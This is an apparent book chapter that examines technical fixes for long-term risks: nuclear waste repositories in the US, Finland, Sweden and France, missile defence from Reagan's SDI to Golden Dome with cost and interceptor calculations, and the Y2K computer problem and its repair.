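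To estimate the dose, the department's scientists built models of rainfall, corrosion, earthquakes, volcanoes and the flow of water. They did not know the right value for many of the quantities in these models, so they gave each a range and ran the models hundreds of times with different values. In simplified form, the figure they compared with the limit was an average over the runs:

mean dose in year t = [D₁(t) + D₂(t) + … + Dₙ(t)] / n

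Here D₁(t) is the dose in year t from the first run, and n is the number of runs. The mean peaked at about 2 millirem a year, far below the limit. In 2014 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear sites, agreed that the design met the rules for the period after closure.

A calculation like this can show which barriers matter most and whether the design would still pass if one of them performed badly. It can also rule out a site if no reasonable set of assumptions brings the dose below the limit. It cannot show that the models include every important process, and an average can hide a bad outcome. If one run in a hundred gave 5,000 millirem and the others gave nothing, the mean would be 50 millirem and the repository would pass.

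Nobody can wait a million years to check a safety prediction, and the longest laboratory corrosion tests have run for decades. Geologists partly make up for this by studying natural cases. At Oklo in Gabon, uranium ore sustained chain reactions about two billion years ago, and much of the resulting waste has hardly moved since. This is encouraging evidence about how such elements behave in rock, but not about how long titanium shields or nickel containers would last. Nobody can forecast how people will live in 500,000 years either, so the EPA told the modellers to assume that people would live much as Nevadans do now.

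### The end of Yucca Mountain

President George W. Bush approved the Yucca Mountain site in 2002, and Congress overrode Nevada's veto. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in June 2008. By then Harry Reid of Nevada led the Senate majority, and Barack Obama had promised during his campaign to stop the project. His administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project in 2011.

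OKDIARIO's *America built a nuclear tomb under the Nevada desert* reports that total spending reached nearly $15 billion and that, according to Congress's auditors, the department gave no technical or safety reason for stopping. But the licensing judges never ruled on the more than 200 technical and legal objections Nevada had filed, so the lack of a stated reason doesn't show that the site was sound and only politics stood in the way.

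The law still names Yucca Mountain as the only permitted site. More than 95,000 tonnes of waste have built up around the country, according to *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage* (Patteson, 2026). Courts have made the government pay electricity companies more than $10 billion because it never collected their spent fuel.

In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as possible hosts for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which would combine fuel factories, waste facilities and perhaps reactors. Pahrump Valley Times' *‘Yucca Mountain is dead’* reports that the department had received 28 applications from 26 states. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the plan, told Straight Arrow's *The US has a nuclear waste problem* that the government was offering approval without money and playing down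 its main aim of finding somewhere to put the waste. Some residents near Harpers Ferry, West Virginia, had reason to share his suspicion, because the state had offered a local quarry before they knew of the plan. The governor later withdrew the offer, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

### A repository in New Mexico

The United States has one working deep repository, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant near Carlsbad, New Mexico. It opened in 1999 in a salt bed about 650 metres down, and takes tools, clothing, sludge and other waste contaminated with plutonium at nuclear weapons factories. Carlsbad was a mining town that wanted the jobs and lobbied for the project.

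The most likely threat to the site is someone drilling for oil or gas without knowing the waste is there. Federal rules let planners count on guards and fences for only 100 years after closure, yet the waste must stay isolated for 10,000 years. In the early 1990s, Sandia National Laboratories asked 13 experts, including linguists, anthropologists, an architect and astronomers, to design a warning that would last that long. No written language is much more than 5,000 years old, so they could not assume that anyone would be able to read a written warning.

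The experts worked in two teams, which both recommended several layers of message, starting with the fact that people had made the place deliberately and ending with scientific details in several languages. One team also sketched landscapes that might frighten visitors without words, such as a field of huge stone thorns, and drafted the line "This place is not a place of honor". Frightening architecture might attract people instead, as the monuments over Egyptian tombs attracted robbers. The experts had no way to test how a reader would react to a stone marker in 10,000 years, even though they could test whether it would survive the weather.

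The repository's first serious failure came after 15 years and was caused by a packing mistake. On 14 February 2014 a drum burst underground and released plutonium and americium. Workers at Los Alamos had packed it with nitrate salts, which feed a fire, and had soaked up liquid with a wheat-based cat litter instead of a mineral one. The mixture heated up until it forced the lid open. Somebody had apparently misheard or miswritten "inorganic" as "organic" when revising the packing instructions.

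About twenty workers took in small amounts of radioactive material, and a little escaped outdoors because ventilation dampers leaked. The repository closed for almost three years. The immediate recovery cost about $500 million, and the *Los Angeles Times* estimated the full cost at around $2 billion.

The accident provides very little evidence about whether the salt will hold the waste for 10,000 years. But it shows that a repository depends on careful institutions during the decades it takes to fill, and that carelessness hundreds of kilometres away can cause an accident. Because the site was still open, investigators could find the cause and the department could look for similar drums. If the same drum had burst after closure, the salt would probably have contained the release, but nobody would have learned from it.

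### Finland, Sweden and France

In 1983, Finland scheduled nuclear waste disposal to start in 2020. The waste company Posiva chose the island of Olkiluoto as the site in 1999. NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel* describes how the municipality of Eurajoki, which already had reactors and could have refused, approved the choice, and how parliament ratified a decision in principle in 2001. That decision required Posiva to confirm its surface surveys by studying the rock at disposal depth. Posiva therefore dug Onkalo, an underground research site that it could later turn into the repository.

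The last stage took longer than planned. Posiva applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021, and the ministry wanted STUK's opinion within two years. Posiva then changed the type of clay, and STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* explains that STUK still had to assess how the new clay would affect long-term safety. The ministry extended the deadline several times. Posiva also rehearsed the process between August 2024 and January 2025, and Tu.no's *Snart klar* (2026) reports that the rehearsal revealed things to improve.

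STUK gave a favourable opinion in August 2026, and on 22 October the government granted the world's first operating licence for a spent fuel repository. The licence covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva has not given a start date and may not begin until STUK has made a final inspection. Posiva must also submit an updated long-term safety case within ten years, although it expects to keep burying fuel until the 2120s.

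In Sweden, drilling crews who arrived to test the rock in the 1980s met angry protests. By the end of that decade, SKB, the Swedish waste company, had learned that suitable rock was easy to find but that "you can't just turn up with a digger", as British government advisers recount in nuclear-news' *UK’s Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) visit to Sweden’s radioactive waste* (2026). SKB then invited municipalities to volunteer. Two in the north voted no in referendums, and SKB left them alone. Eventually two places that already had nuclear plants competed for the repository, and SKB chose Forsmark in 2009. Construction began in 2025.

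Local consent helped, but these towns were unusual because many residents worked in the nuclear industry and already lived beside the waste. Consent also depends on whom a government asks. Officials in Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, generally supported the repository planned there, while the state of Nevada fought it.

France has relied more on national law. A 1991 act ordered 15 years of research before parliament chose a method. In 2006 parliament chose deep disposal and required it to remain reversible for at least 100 years. A 2016 act defined reversibility as each generation's ability to continue with the next stage or reconsider earlier choices, which includes being able to remove waste.

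The French repository, Cigéo, would hold 83,000 cubic metres of waste in clay near the village of Bure. Opponents disrupted a public debate about it in 2013. In May 2026, 28 associations and about 60 citizens failed to persuade a court to postpone the public inquiry, according to Boursorama's *Déchets radioactifs*. The inquiry received 1,528 comments in favour and 1,548 against. La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo* reports that the commissioners still backed the project in September, with two reservations. They wanted a review of reversibility sent to parliament every five years and a pilot phase limited to 6,000 packages.

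The government could authorise construction in 2027, and the first waste would arrive around 2050. Révolution Énergétique's *Déchets nucléaires* puts the latest cost at €33.36 billion, €8 billion more than the 2016 estimate, partly because of inflation.

### Adaptive staging and the duty to finish

In its 2003 report *One Step at a Time*, a committee of the US National Research Council called this step-by-step approach "adaptive staging". At the end of each stage, managers review what they have learned, publish an updated safety case, and only then decide whether to go on, change the design or go back. Under "linear staging", they fix the whole route in advance and treat each stage as a milestone on a schedule. The committee suggested starting with a pilot stage using a small amount of waste, but still regarded a closed repository as the goal.

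The American programme went against much of the committee's advice. It had one site and a legal deadline, so any unwelcome discovery threatened the whole project. Finland's programme was closer to that advice, since each licence depended on evidence from the previous stage and the regulator, STUK, could wait for an answer about clay. Adaptive staging also has drawbacks. Engineers must keep alternatives available, a review can become an excuse for delay, and residents may not trust a plan whose managers say they might change it.

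Opponents of final closure say the waste should stay accessible. Later generations may find a better treatment, or want to reuse the spent fuel, which still contains most of its original uranium. They would also find a leak sooner. Some campaigners call this rolling stewardship, in which each generation trains the next to look after the waste.

Critics reply that reversibility without an end date turns disposal back into storage. The people who used the electricity would pass the expense and the danger to descendants who had no say in it. Open tunnels also need pumps, ventilation and guards, and a war or an economic collapse could interrupt all three. Society would then have to maintain the vigilance that Weinberg's bargain requires for as long as the waste lasts.

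Sealing a repository takes away less choice than critics suggest. A society with good mining equipment could still dig up a canister, at considerable expense, while one that had lost its technology would be better off without easy access. Swedish government advisers sensibly proposed in the 1980s that a repository should make later monitoring and repair unnecessary but not impossible. This rule favours keeping the tunnels open while workers fill them and evidence is still coming in, then closing them by an agreed procedure. It works less well for waste that later generations might want to reuse, because each extra decade of access delays the protection that burial is meant to provide.

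Some duties will continue after Posiva seals Onkalo. The Finnish state will take over responsibility for the fuel, and the licence requires Posiva to preserve the essential records so that it can pass them on.

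## A shield against nuclear missiles: from Reagan's initiative to Golden Dome

Weinberg had called the hydrogen bomb a technical fix for war. After the Baruch Plan failed, the United States and the Soviet Union came to rely on fear of the bomb to prevent war. Each built thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, and neither could stop more than a few of the other's. On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked for another technical fix, for the danger the bomb itself posed. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) called on the scientists who had created nuclear weapons to make them "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars".

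### The case against deterrence

Reagan acknowledged that deterrence, the threat to answer a nuclear attack with another, had helped to prevent nuclear war for more than three decades, but he objected to relying on retaliation. "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" he asked. His supporters argued that deterrence requires a government to be ready to kill tens of millions of civilians who had no part in the decision to attack. If the threat fails, carrying it out protects nobody. Deterrence also depends on an opponent who is rational and in full control of his weapons, so it cannot prevent an accidental launch.

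Many of SDI's opponents shared this discomfort. In May 1983 the American Catholic bishops accepted deterrence only as a temporary step towards disarmament. The two sides disagreed mostly about whether a shield could work, and what would happen if it worked only partly.

Reagan was more cautious about missile defence than his best-known phrase suggests. He said a shield might take until the end of the century or longer to build, and that the United States must keep its nuclear deterrent in the meantime. He also admitted that combining defences with offensive weapons could look aggressive. A perfect shield would have made deterrence unnecessary, but the Soviets mainly feared that one too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. That could make deterrence less stable, because each side would have more reason to shoot first in a crisis.

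### Decoys and Nitze's test

A missile fired from North Korea would reach Boston in about 40 minutes. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides such a flight into three phases. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the rocket is still burning, so it is easy to see. It has not yet released its warheads, but an interceptor must already be close by to reach it in time. In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The terminal phase begins when they re-enter the atmosphere and lasts less than a minute, so interceptors on the ground can protect only a small area around them.

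The midcourse phase gives the defender the most time, but there is no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, so a balloon coated in aluminium follows the same path as a warhead. An attacker can release many balloons and put the warhead inside one, so that it looks like a decoy. If the defender cannot tell which object is the warhead, it has to shoot at all of them. An attacker could also explode a nuclear weapon in space to blind the radars. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide.

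An opponent can keep adding missiles and decoys as the shield improves. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, said any defence had to be effective, able to survive an attack on itself, and "cost-effective at the margin". The last phrase means that stopping one more missile must cost the defender less than adding it costs the attacker. Otherwise the attacker can defeat the shield cheaply, and both sides end up with more weapons.

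The administration adopted Nitze's criteria, and Congress wrote the conditions on survival and marginal cost into law that year. The government had therefore set conditions for deploying the system while still developing it.

### Reykjavik and the end of SDI

Early plans for SDI gave a large role to lasers and particle beams. Edward Teller promoted an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. The Livermore laboratory tested the idea underground, but scientists at Los Alamos found that the measuring instruments had made the beam appear brighter than it was.

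In April 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society, which had access to classified research, reported that every candidate beam weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. The group estimated that it would take a decade or more of intensive research even to learn whether such weapons could work and survive an attack. It did not study interceptors that destroy a missile by colliding with it, so its findings did not rule out every kind of shield.

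Six months earlier, a dispute over SDI had prevented agreement at the most ambitious disarmament talks of the Cold War, held between Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They discussed halving their long-range nuclear forces within five years and then eliminating all ballistic missiles, and at one point all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that the United States limit its work on space defences to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused because he wanted a shield as insurance against cheating. He offered to share it, but Gorbachev doubted the offer, saying that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment.

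If the physicists were right, Reagan would have lost little by confining SDI to the laboratory for ten years, because most of the work belonged there anyway. His defenders answer that SDI had made Gorbachev willing to bargain, and that Reagan's own generals and allies might have blocked the abolition of nuclear missiles. What happened next supports neither side completely. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI, and the two leaders signed it that December. The United States therefore got the treaty without giving up SDI, but also without having a shield to use as leverage.

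By the late 1980s planners had turned from beams to small interceptors. The best-known design was Brilliant Pebbles, a large number of satellites, each carrying a rocket-propelled kill vehicle. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) explains that each satellite would have its own sensors, so it would not need other satellites to find its target. The Clinton administration cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993 and redirected the SDI office towards defence against shorter-range missiles.

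The Center for History and New Media puts spending on SDI at more than $60 billion by the end of the century, a figure that must include its successor programmes, and notes that no operable system resulted. The research did contribute to later interceptors such as the PAC-3 version of the Patriot, which hits shorter-range missiles directly. These weapons are useful, but their job is much easier than the one Reagan described.

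### How many interceptors?

An interceptor in orbit can reach a missile during its boost phase, before the missile releases any decoys. But a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and cannot stay above a launch site, so planners need enough satellites that one is always nearby.

A simple calculation gives the scale. Suppose an interceptor flies at 4 kilometres per second and has 150 seconds before the missile's engine stops. It can reach anything within 600 kilometres. The number needed, N, is the Earth's surface area divided by the area of a circle of that radius:

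N = 4πR² / π(vt)² = (2R / vt)²

Here R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometres, v is the interceptor's speed and t is its flight time. The formula gives about 450 interceptors in orbit for each one within reach. Ten missiles launched together from the same place require ten interceptors within reach, and therefore about 4,500 in orbit, because nearly all of them would be too far away to reach the missiles at the moment of the attack.

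Because flight time is squared in the calculation, a short delay greatly increases the number of interceptors needed. If commanders used 30 of the 150 seconds to decide whether the launch was real, the number needed for a single missile would rise from 450 to about 700.

The calculation omits several factors that would raise the number, since circles must overlap to cover a sphere, interceptors take time to reach full speed, and some would fail. However, the satellites need not cover the whole Earth, which would lower the number. A satellite whose orbit tilts 45 degrees from the equator never passes over higher latitudes, and spends more of its time near 45 degrees than near the equator. North Korea lies at about 40 degrees. The American Physical Society estimates that choosing orbits to favour such latitudes could at most halve its own figures, and perhaps reduce them by less, because missiles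 aimed at different American cities would have to be hit at different latitudes.

Its 2025 study used a more detailed model, with the same interceptor speed and orbits tilted by 45 degrees. The Hwasong-15, a liquid-fueled North Korean missile, burns for almost five minutes. The newer, solid-fueled Hwasong-18 burns for just under three.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors with 30 seconds to decide |
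|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 4 Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Even these constellations would leave Alaska and parts of the northern United States unprotected, because missiles aimed there must be hit several seconds earlier. North Korea made the problem roughly four times harder by changing the fuel in its missiles.

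The Society estimated that 5,500 interceptors would cost $100 billion to $180 billion to build and launch, not counting replacements. That is $10 billion to $18 billion for each missile in the attack, while one more missile would cost about $20 million, based on the cost of an American one. The study rounds the ratio to 1,000 to 1, so by its estimate a shield in space fails Nitze's test by a wide margin.

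### What Golden Dome would cost

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a shield for the whole country, with interceptors in space as well as on land and at sea. The programme, now called Golden Dome, was supposed to protect against every kind of missile attack, including one by Russia or China. In May 2025 Trump said it would cost $175 billion. The Pentagon now puts the cost at $185 billion over about ten years.

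The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The largest item, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, is a constellation of 7,800 space-based interceptors, enough to take two shots at each of ten missiles launched together. Air resistance would bring each interceptor down after about five years, so the government would have to buy roughly 30,000 to keep 7,800 in orbit. The constellation would account for $743 billion of the total.

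The two totals measure different things. CBO priced the system that Trump's order describes, using technology whose cost is known, and included 20 years of operation. The Pentagon's figure covers a shorter period and a secret design, and it may leave out interceptors that the armed services buy from their own budgets. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs Golden Dome, complained in Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026) that CBO had never asked what he was building. David Mosher of CBO replied in August that Guetlein's office had refused to meet. According to Federal News Network, Mosher added that knowing Guetlein's plans would not have changed the estimate, because CBO was pricing the system described in the order.

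Both figures could be right, but only if the Pentagon is planning something much smaller than Trump ordered or expects much of the money to come from other accounts. Leaving out the space interceptors would not close the gap, since the rest of CBO's system would still cost $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026). Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research institute, has published a range of $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. That range is so wide that it makes little sense to ask what Golden Dome costs until someone has specified what it must stop.

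Guetlein has partly answered that question. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that the first stage, due in 2028, should deter a surprise strike on the country's leaders or a limited attack by a smaller power such as North Korea. This stage will mostly connect equipment the military already owns. A second stage, planned for 2035, would add technology that is not ready yet.

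### Prototypes and a condition

The Space Force has hired 12 companies to develop prototype space interceptors, under agreements worth up to $3.2 billion, and wants to demonstrate them by 2028. Some have already lost parts of the work. The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО* reports, citing Bloomberg, that the Pentagon dropped SpaceX and two others from the contest to write software for controlling the interceptors, after disappointing results in the first phase. Two more firms lost their places in a contest for launching interceptors from satellites. Eliminating weak designs early is a sensible way to run such a programme.

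In July 2026 the military tested an early version of the wider system and shot down every target it launched. Guetlein said this proved that the investment would "absolutely be effective against the threat". The test shows that existing parts can work together against targets the military chose and knew were coming. It does not show whether they could stop an attack in which an enemy chose the time, the number of missiles and the decoys. Because no government can rehearse a real nuclear attack, the shield's first full trial would be an actual one, and failure could destroy a city.

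In April Guetlein told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon would not produce boost-phase interceptors, the most expensive part of Golden Dome, if they were "not affordable and scalable", according to Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome czar signals space-based interceptors not guaranteed, as DoD weighs cost* (2026). He said he had other ways to meet the threat. The government could therefore cancel the interceptors before it buys thousands of satellites, but he has not published the price at which it would do so. His condition is also weaker than Nitze's, because a constellation could fit within the Pentagon's budget and still cost far more than the missiles an enemy would need to overwhelm it.

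Golden Dome's future may depend on Congress. Most of its money so far has come from a budget bill that Republicans passed without Democratic votes, and the Pentagon put only $398 million of its $17.5 billion request for 2027 in the ordinary defence budget. In November, DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported that the programme was running on money it had already committed. Democrats, many of whom doubt the need for the shield, take control of Congress in January 2027.

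### The case for a smaller shield

Many supporters of missile defence do not expect an impenetrable shield. Tom Karako, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no air defence can protect an entire country all the time. The Atlantic Council, another Washington research institute, has published a case for stronger defence against limited attacks that starts from the growth of North Korea's arsenal. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* also argues for protection against Russian and Chinese missiles.

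Unlike deterrence, a limited defence might stop an accidental or unauthorised launch. Even an imperfect shield could also make a small attack less attractive, because a government that fired two or three missiles to frighten Washington into backing down would not know whether any would get through. It might have to choose between a much larger attack and none.

Nitze's test may also be too strict for a rich country facing a poor one. The American economy is several hundred times the size of North Korea's, so the United States could spend far more to stop each missile than North Korea spends to build it and still keep up for a while, though this argument doesn't work against China.

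Supporters also say that older cost estimates assume outdated prices. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025) suggests that commercial progress may have made space interceptors viable, and FPRI points out that SpaceX's Starlink network already has more than 10,000 satellites. SDI's planners had no comparable launch industry. *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) reports that CBO found cheaper launch would cut earlier estimates for smaller constellations by up to 40 per cent, with the lowest falling from $264 billion to $161 billion.

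Most of that saving has now been made. In CBO's 2026 estimate, launch accounts for less than 5 per cent of the cost of the interceptors, so even free launches would barely change the total. The satellites, at an average of $22 million each, would have to become much cheaper. Starlink shows that this is possible for communications satellites. The American Physical Society puts the cost of Starlink at about $3 million per tonne, including launch, compared with at least $32 million per tonne for interceptors. At Starlink's price, the 4,000 interceptors needed against ten Hwasong-15s would cost about $7 billion. That would be remarkable for a weapon, and the Society knows of no Pentagon programme that has achieved anything similar. Even then, the defence would spend about 35 times as much as the attacker for each missile.

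### Objections to limited defence

Lamb and Grego (2026), two of the physicists who led the Society's 2025 study, reply to the case for a smaller shield in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. They see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack for the foreseeable future, and they argue that limited attacks would not be easy to stop either. They cite figures from the supporters' own analysis: North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 missiles with several warheads each, one Russian submarine could fire 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads, and a single missile launched by accident could carry five to ten.

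Lamb and Grego also point to the record of missile defence. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on it in about seven decades and, they say, has never demonstrated that it could stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. The current system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. President George W. Bush ordered it into service by 2004, after withdrawing from the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. The military installed most of the interceptors before their design had passed an intercept test, and engineers have been trying to fix the resulting problems ever since. Because commanders would fire four or five interceptors at each object they could not identify, about ten good decoys could use up all 44.

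Iron Dome, the Israeli system whose name Trump first borrowed, is weak evidence that the shield would work. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* notes that it succeeded against simple short-range rockets. Long-range warheads travel about seven times as fast. A better comparison is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israeli and American defences stopped an estimated 60 to 80 per cent of the ballistic missiles that reached them. That was a success against conventional warheads aimed at air bases, but a single nuclear warhead getting through to a city would have been a catastrophe.

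### How Russia and China have reacted

Since the United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Russia has announced a nuclear-powered underwater drone and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, both of which could avoid American missile defences. These investments suggest that Russia is not sure its ordinary missiles will always get through. China has built hundreds of new missile silos, and in 2021 it reportedly tested a weapon that entered orbit before gliding down. The Pentagon has said that China justifies its decoys and multiple warheads as a response to American defences.

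This justification may not be the real reason, since China might have wanted a larger arsenal anyway as it became richer and its rivalry with the United States grew. The evidence that defences affect which weapons countries build is therefore stronger than the evidence that they affect how many. In the 1960s, for example, the United States developed missiles with several warheads partly to overcome Soviet defences.

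General Chance Saltzman, who led the Space Force, described the American interceptors as a response to rivals that had already put interceptors in space. A spokesperson later said he meant weapons for attacking satellites, including a Chinese satellite with a grappling arm. The distinction may not matter much to Beijing, since American space interceptors could also attack satellites. Orbits tilted no more than 45 degrees from the equator would keep the interceptors away from missiles rising from Russia's present launch sites, but not from China's.

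CBO expects that Russia or China could use their existing missiles to overwhelm the $1.2 trillion system it analyzed, but that they might still build more missiles to be certain of doing so. New START has expired, and no treaty now limits how many missiles either country can add.

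## The year 2000 computer problem and the move to quantum-safe encryption

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, arose because many programs stored only the last two digits of each year and assumed that the first two were 19. They would therefore treat 2000 as 1900. Unlike a nuclear attack, the problem had a known date, and engineers could rehearse it by setting a clock forward.

The same fault had already produced some odd results. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, tells of Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, who received an invitation in 1992 to join a class for four-year-olds. She was 104. A computer had stored her birth year, 1888, as 88, and it worked out her age by subtraction:

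92 − 88 = 4

With four-digit years, the calculation would have been 1992 − 1888 = 104. In 2000, the two-digit method would give someone born in 1965 an age of −65. Programs that calculated pensions, interest and expiry dates used similar arithmetic.

### Decades of warning

Programmers in the 1960s had good reason to leave the century out of dates, since they often kept data on 80-column punched cards and computer storage was very expensive. Alan Greenspan, who later ran the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs, had been proud of the space he saved, and had never thought they would last more than a few years.

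Bob Bemer, who helped create the business programming language COBOL, had made four-digit years possible by the end of the 1950s. Bemer later explained that programmers only had to write "PIC 9999" instead of "PIC 99" for a four-digit year. He published warnings in 1971 and 1979. According to Time's *The History And The Hype*, they met with derision. IBM had already made two-digit years standard on its dominant System/360 computers. The Pentagon promised to change its dates around 1974 but did nothing.

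The Collingridge dilemma does not explain this delay, because anyone could work out what would fail and when, and the correction was cheap while there was little code. But a manager who paid for it in 1975 would have seen no benefit for 25 years, and would have expected to replace the program long before then. Programs that used four-digit years also had trouble exchanging data with the many that used two digits. A British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995 found that 70 per cent of computer managers but only 15 per cent of senior managers were fully aware of the problem, and that 8 per cent of the organisations had done a full audit.

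### The repair

Owners first had to find out what software they had, because many had never kept a list. They could then widen every year to four digits, or use a cheaper method called windowing. A windowed program might read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. Windowing left the stored data unchanged, but the program would fail again once it had to handle dates after 2029.

Testing showed which faults mattered. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, so nobody could get in or out, and the time clocks that recorded employees' hours stopped working. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates, of which about three had a fault. Organisations also wrote contingency plans in case they missed some systems, which usually meant adding staff and going back to paper.

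The US government started slowly. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by Congress's auditors, records that only 21 per cent of the main agencies' critical systems were ready in May 1997. In 1998 President Clinton put John Koskinen, a former budget official, in charge of coordination. Koskinen wrote in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020) that he might have been the only person willing to take the job. The White House's deadline for finishing work on the critical systems was March 1999, and GAO's review records that 99.9 per cent were ready in December 1999.

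By 1997, auditors were warning that they might not approve the accounts of a business whose critical systems could fail. Congress passed a law in 1998 that protected companies from some lawsuits if they shared information about the problem in good faith. A second law, in July 1999, encouraged companies to fix faults before going to court.

The US federal government spent $8.34 billion on Y2K, according to the budget office figure in the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The country as a whole spent about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates are much rougher. Koskinen put the total at $200 billion in Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999), while the Senate committee also cites estimates of $320 billion and $500 billion. Nobody made a full count, and many organisations assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code.

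Automated tools greatly reduced the price of repairing software for the year 2000. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored and the World Bank paid for, reports that repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 a line in 1996. Experts expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above $4, but it fell to a few cents. The tools were the closest thing to a technical fix, though owners still had to find their code, test it and check that their suppliers had done the same.

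### Predictions of collapse

Even respectable forecasts were alarming. The Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70 per cent. In FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*, Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said in June 1998 that he could not tell whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession. Other writers expected power and water to fail and society to break down. Gary North, a Christian fundamentalist, combined this forecast with religious prophecy. Some who expected this collapse hoped that a simpler and better society would follow. Jerry Falwell, a Baptist preacher, suggested that God might use the bug to humble the United States.

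There was no general panic, but some households stored water and canned food, and American sales of food and medicine at the end of 1999 were well above normal. At least one bank worldwide ran out of cash and closed for a day. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some countries they considered unprepared.

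As repairs and tests progressed, official forecasts became calmer, and the people closest to the repairs largely foresaw the quiet result. In early 1999 the Senate committee said that talk of the "death of civilization" was greatly exaggerated but still called for more work, according to Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions*. From September, the Cooperation Center predicted few serious disruptions. In November the US Commerce Department rejected the forecasts of recession, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* reported.

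### What failed in 2000

Some computers failed, but most people rarely noticed. A ground station that processed data from American spy satellites was out of service until 3 January. Wind-shear alarms failed at eight US sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. By mid-February, contractors for Medicare, the American health programme for older people, had received more than 50,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099.

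The worst known harm from the year 2000 problem occurred in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women between January and May 2000. Nobody noticed the fault for months, and as a result staff wrongly told more than 150 women that they had a low risk of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome.

Official lists are incomplete, because organisations had no reason to publicise faults they had already fixed. The Senate committee counted 32 countries that officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported problems in many of them. Still, a failure large enough to close banks or black out a city would have been hard to hide.

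### Was the money wasted?

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argues that most of the work done to prepare computers for the year 2000 was unnecessary. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had publicly doubted the danger in 1999, notes that there was little trouble in Italy, whose coordinating body first met in February 1999, or in poorer countries, which did even less. Small businesses and schools that had made few preparations also reopened without much trouble. He accepts that a few critical systems needed repair beforehand, but thinks most organisations should have waited to see what broke and then fixed it, a policy known as "fix on failure".

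Quiggin adds that the evidence was available by mid-1999. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, and consultants at the Gartner Group had estimated that 35 per cent of all failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even if all repairs stopped. This is a good argument against much of the spending in late 1999, but it has little bearing on earlier spending, because by then organisations had been repairing their most important systems for years.

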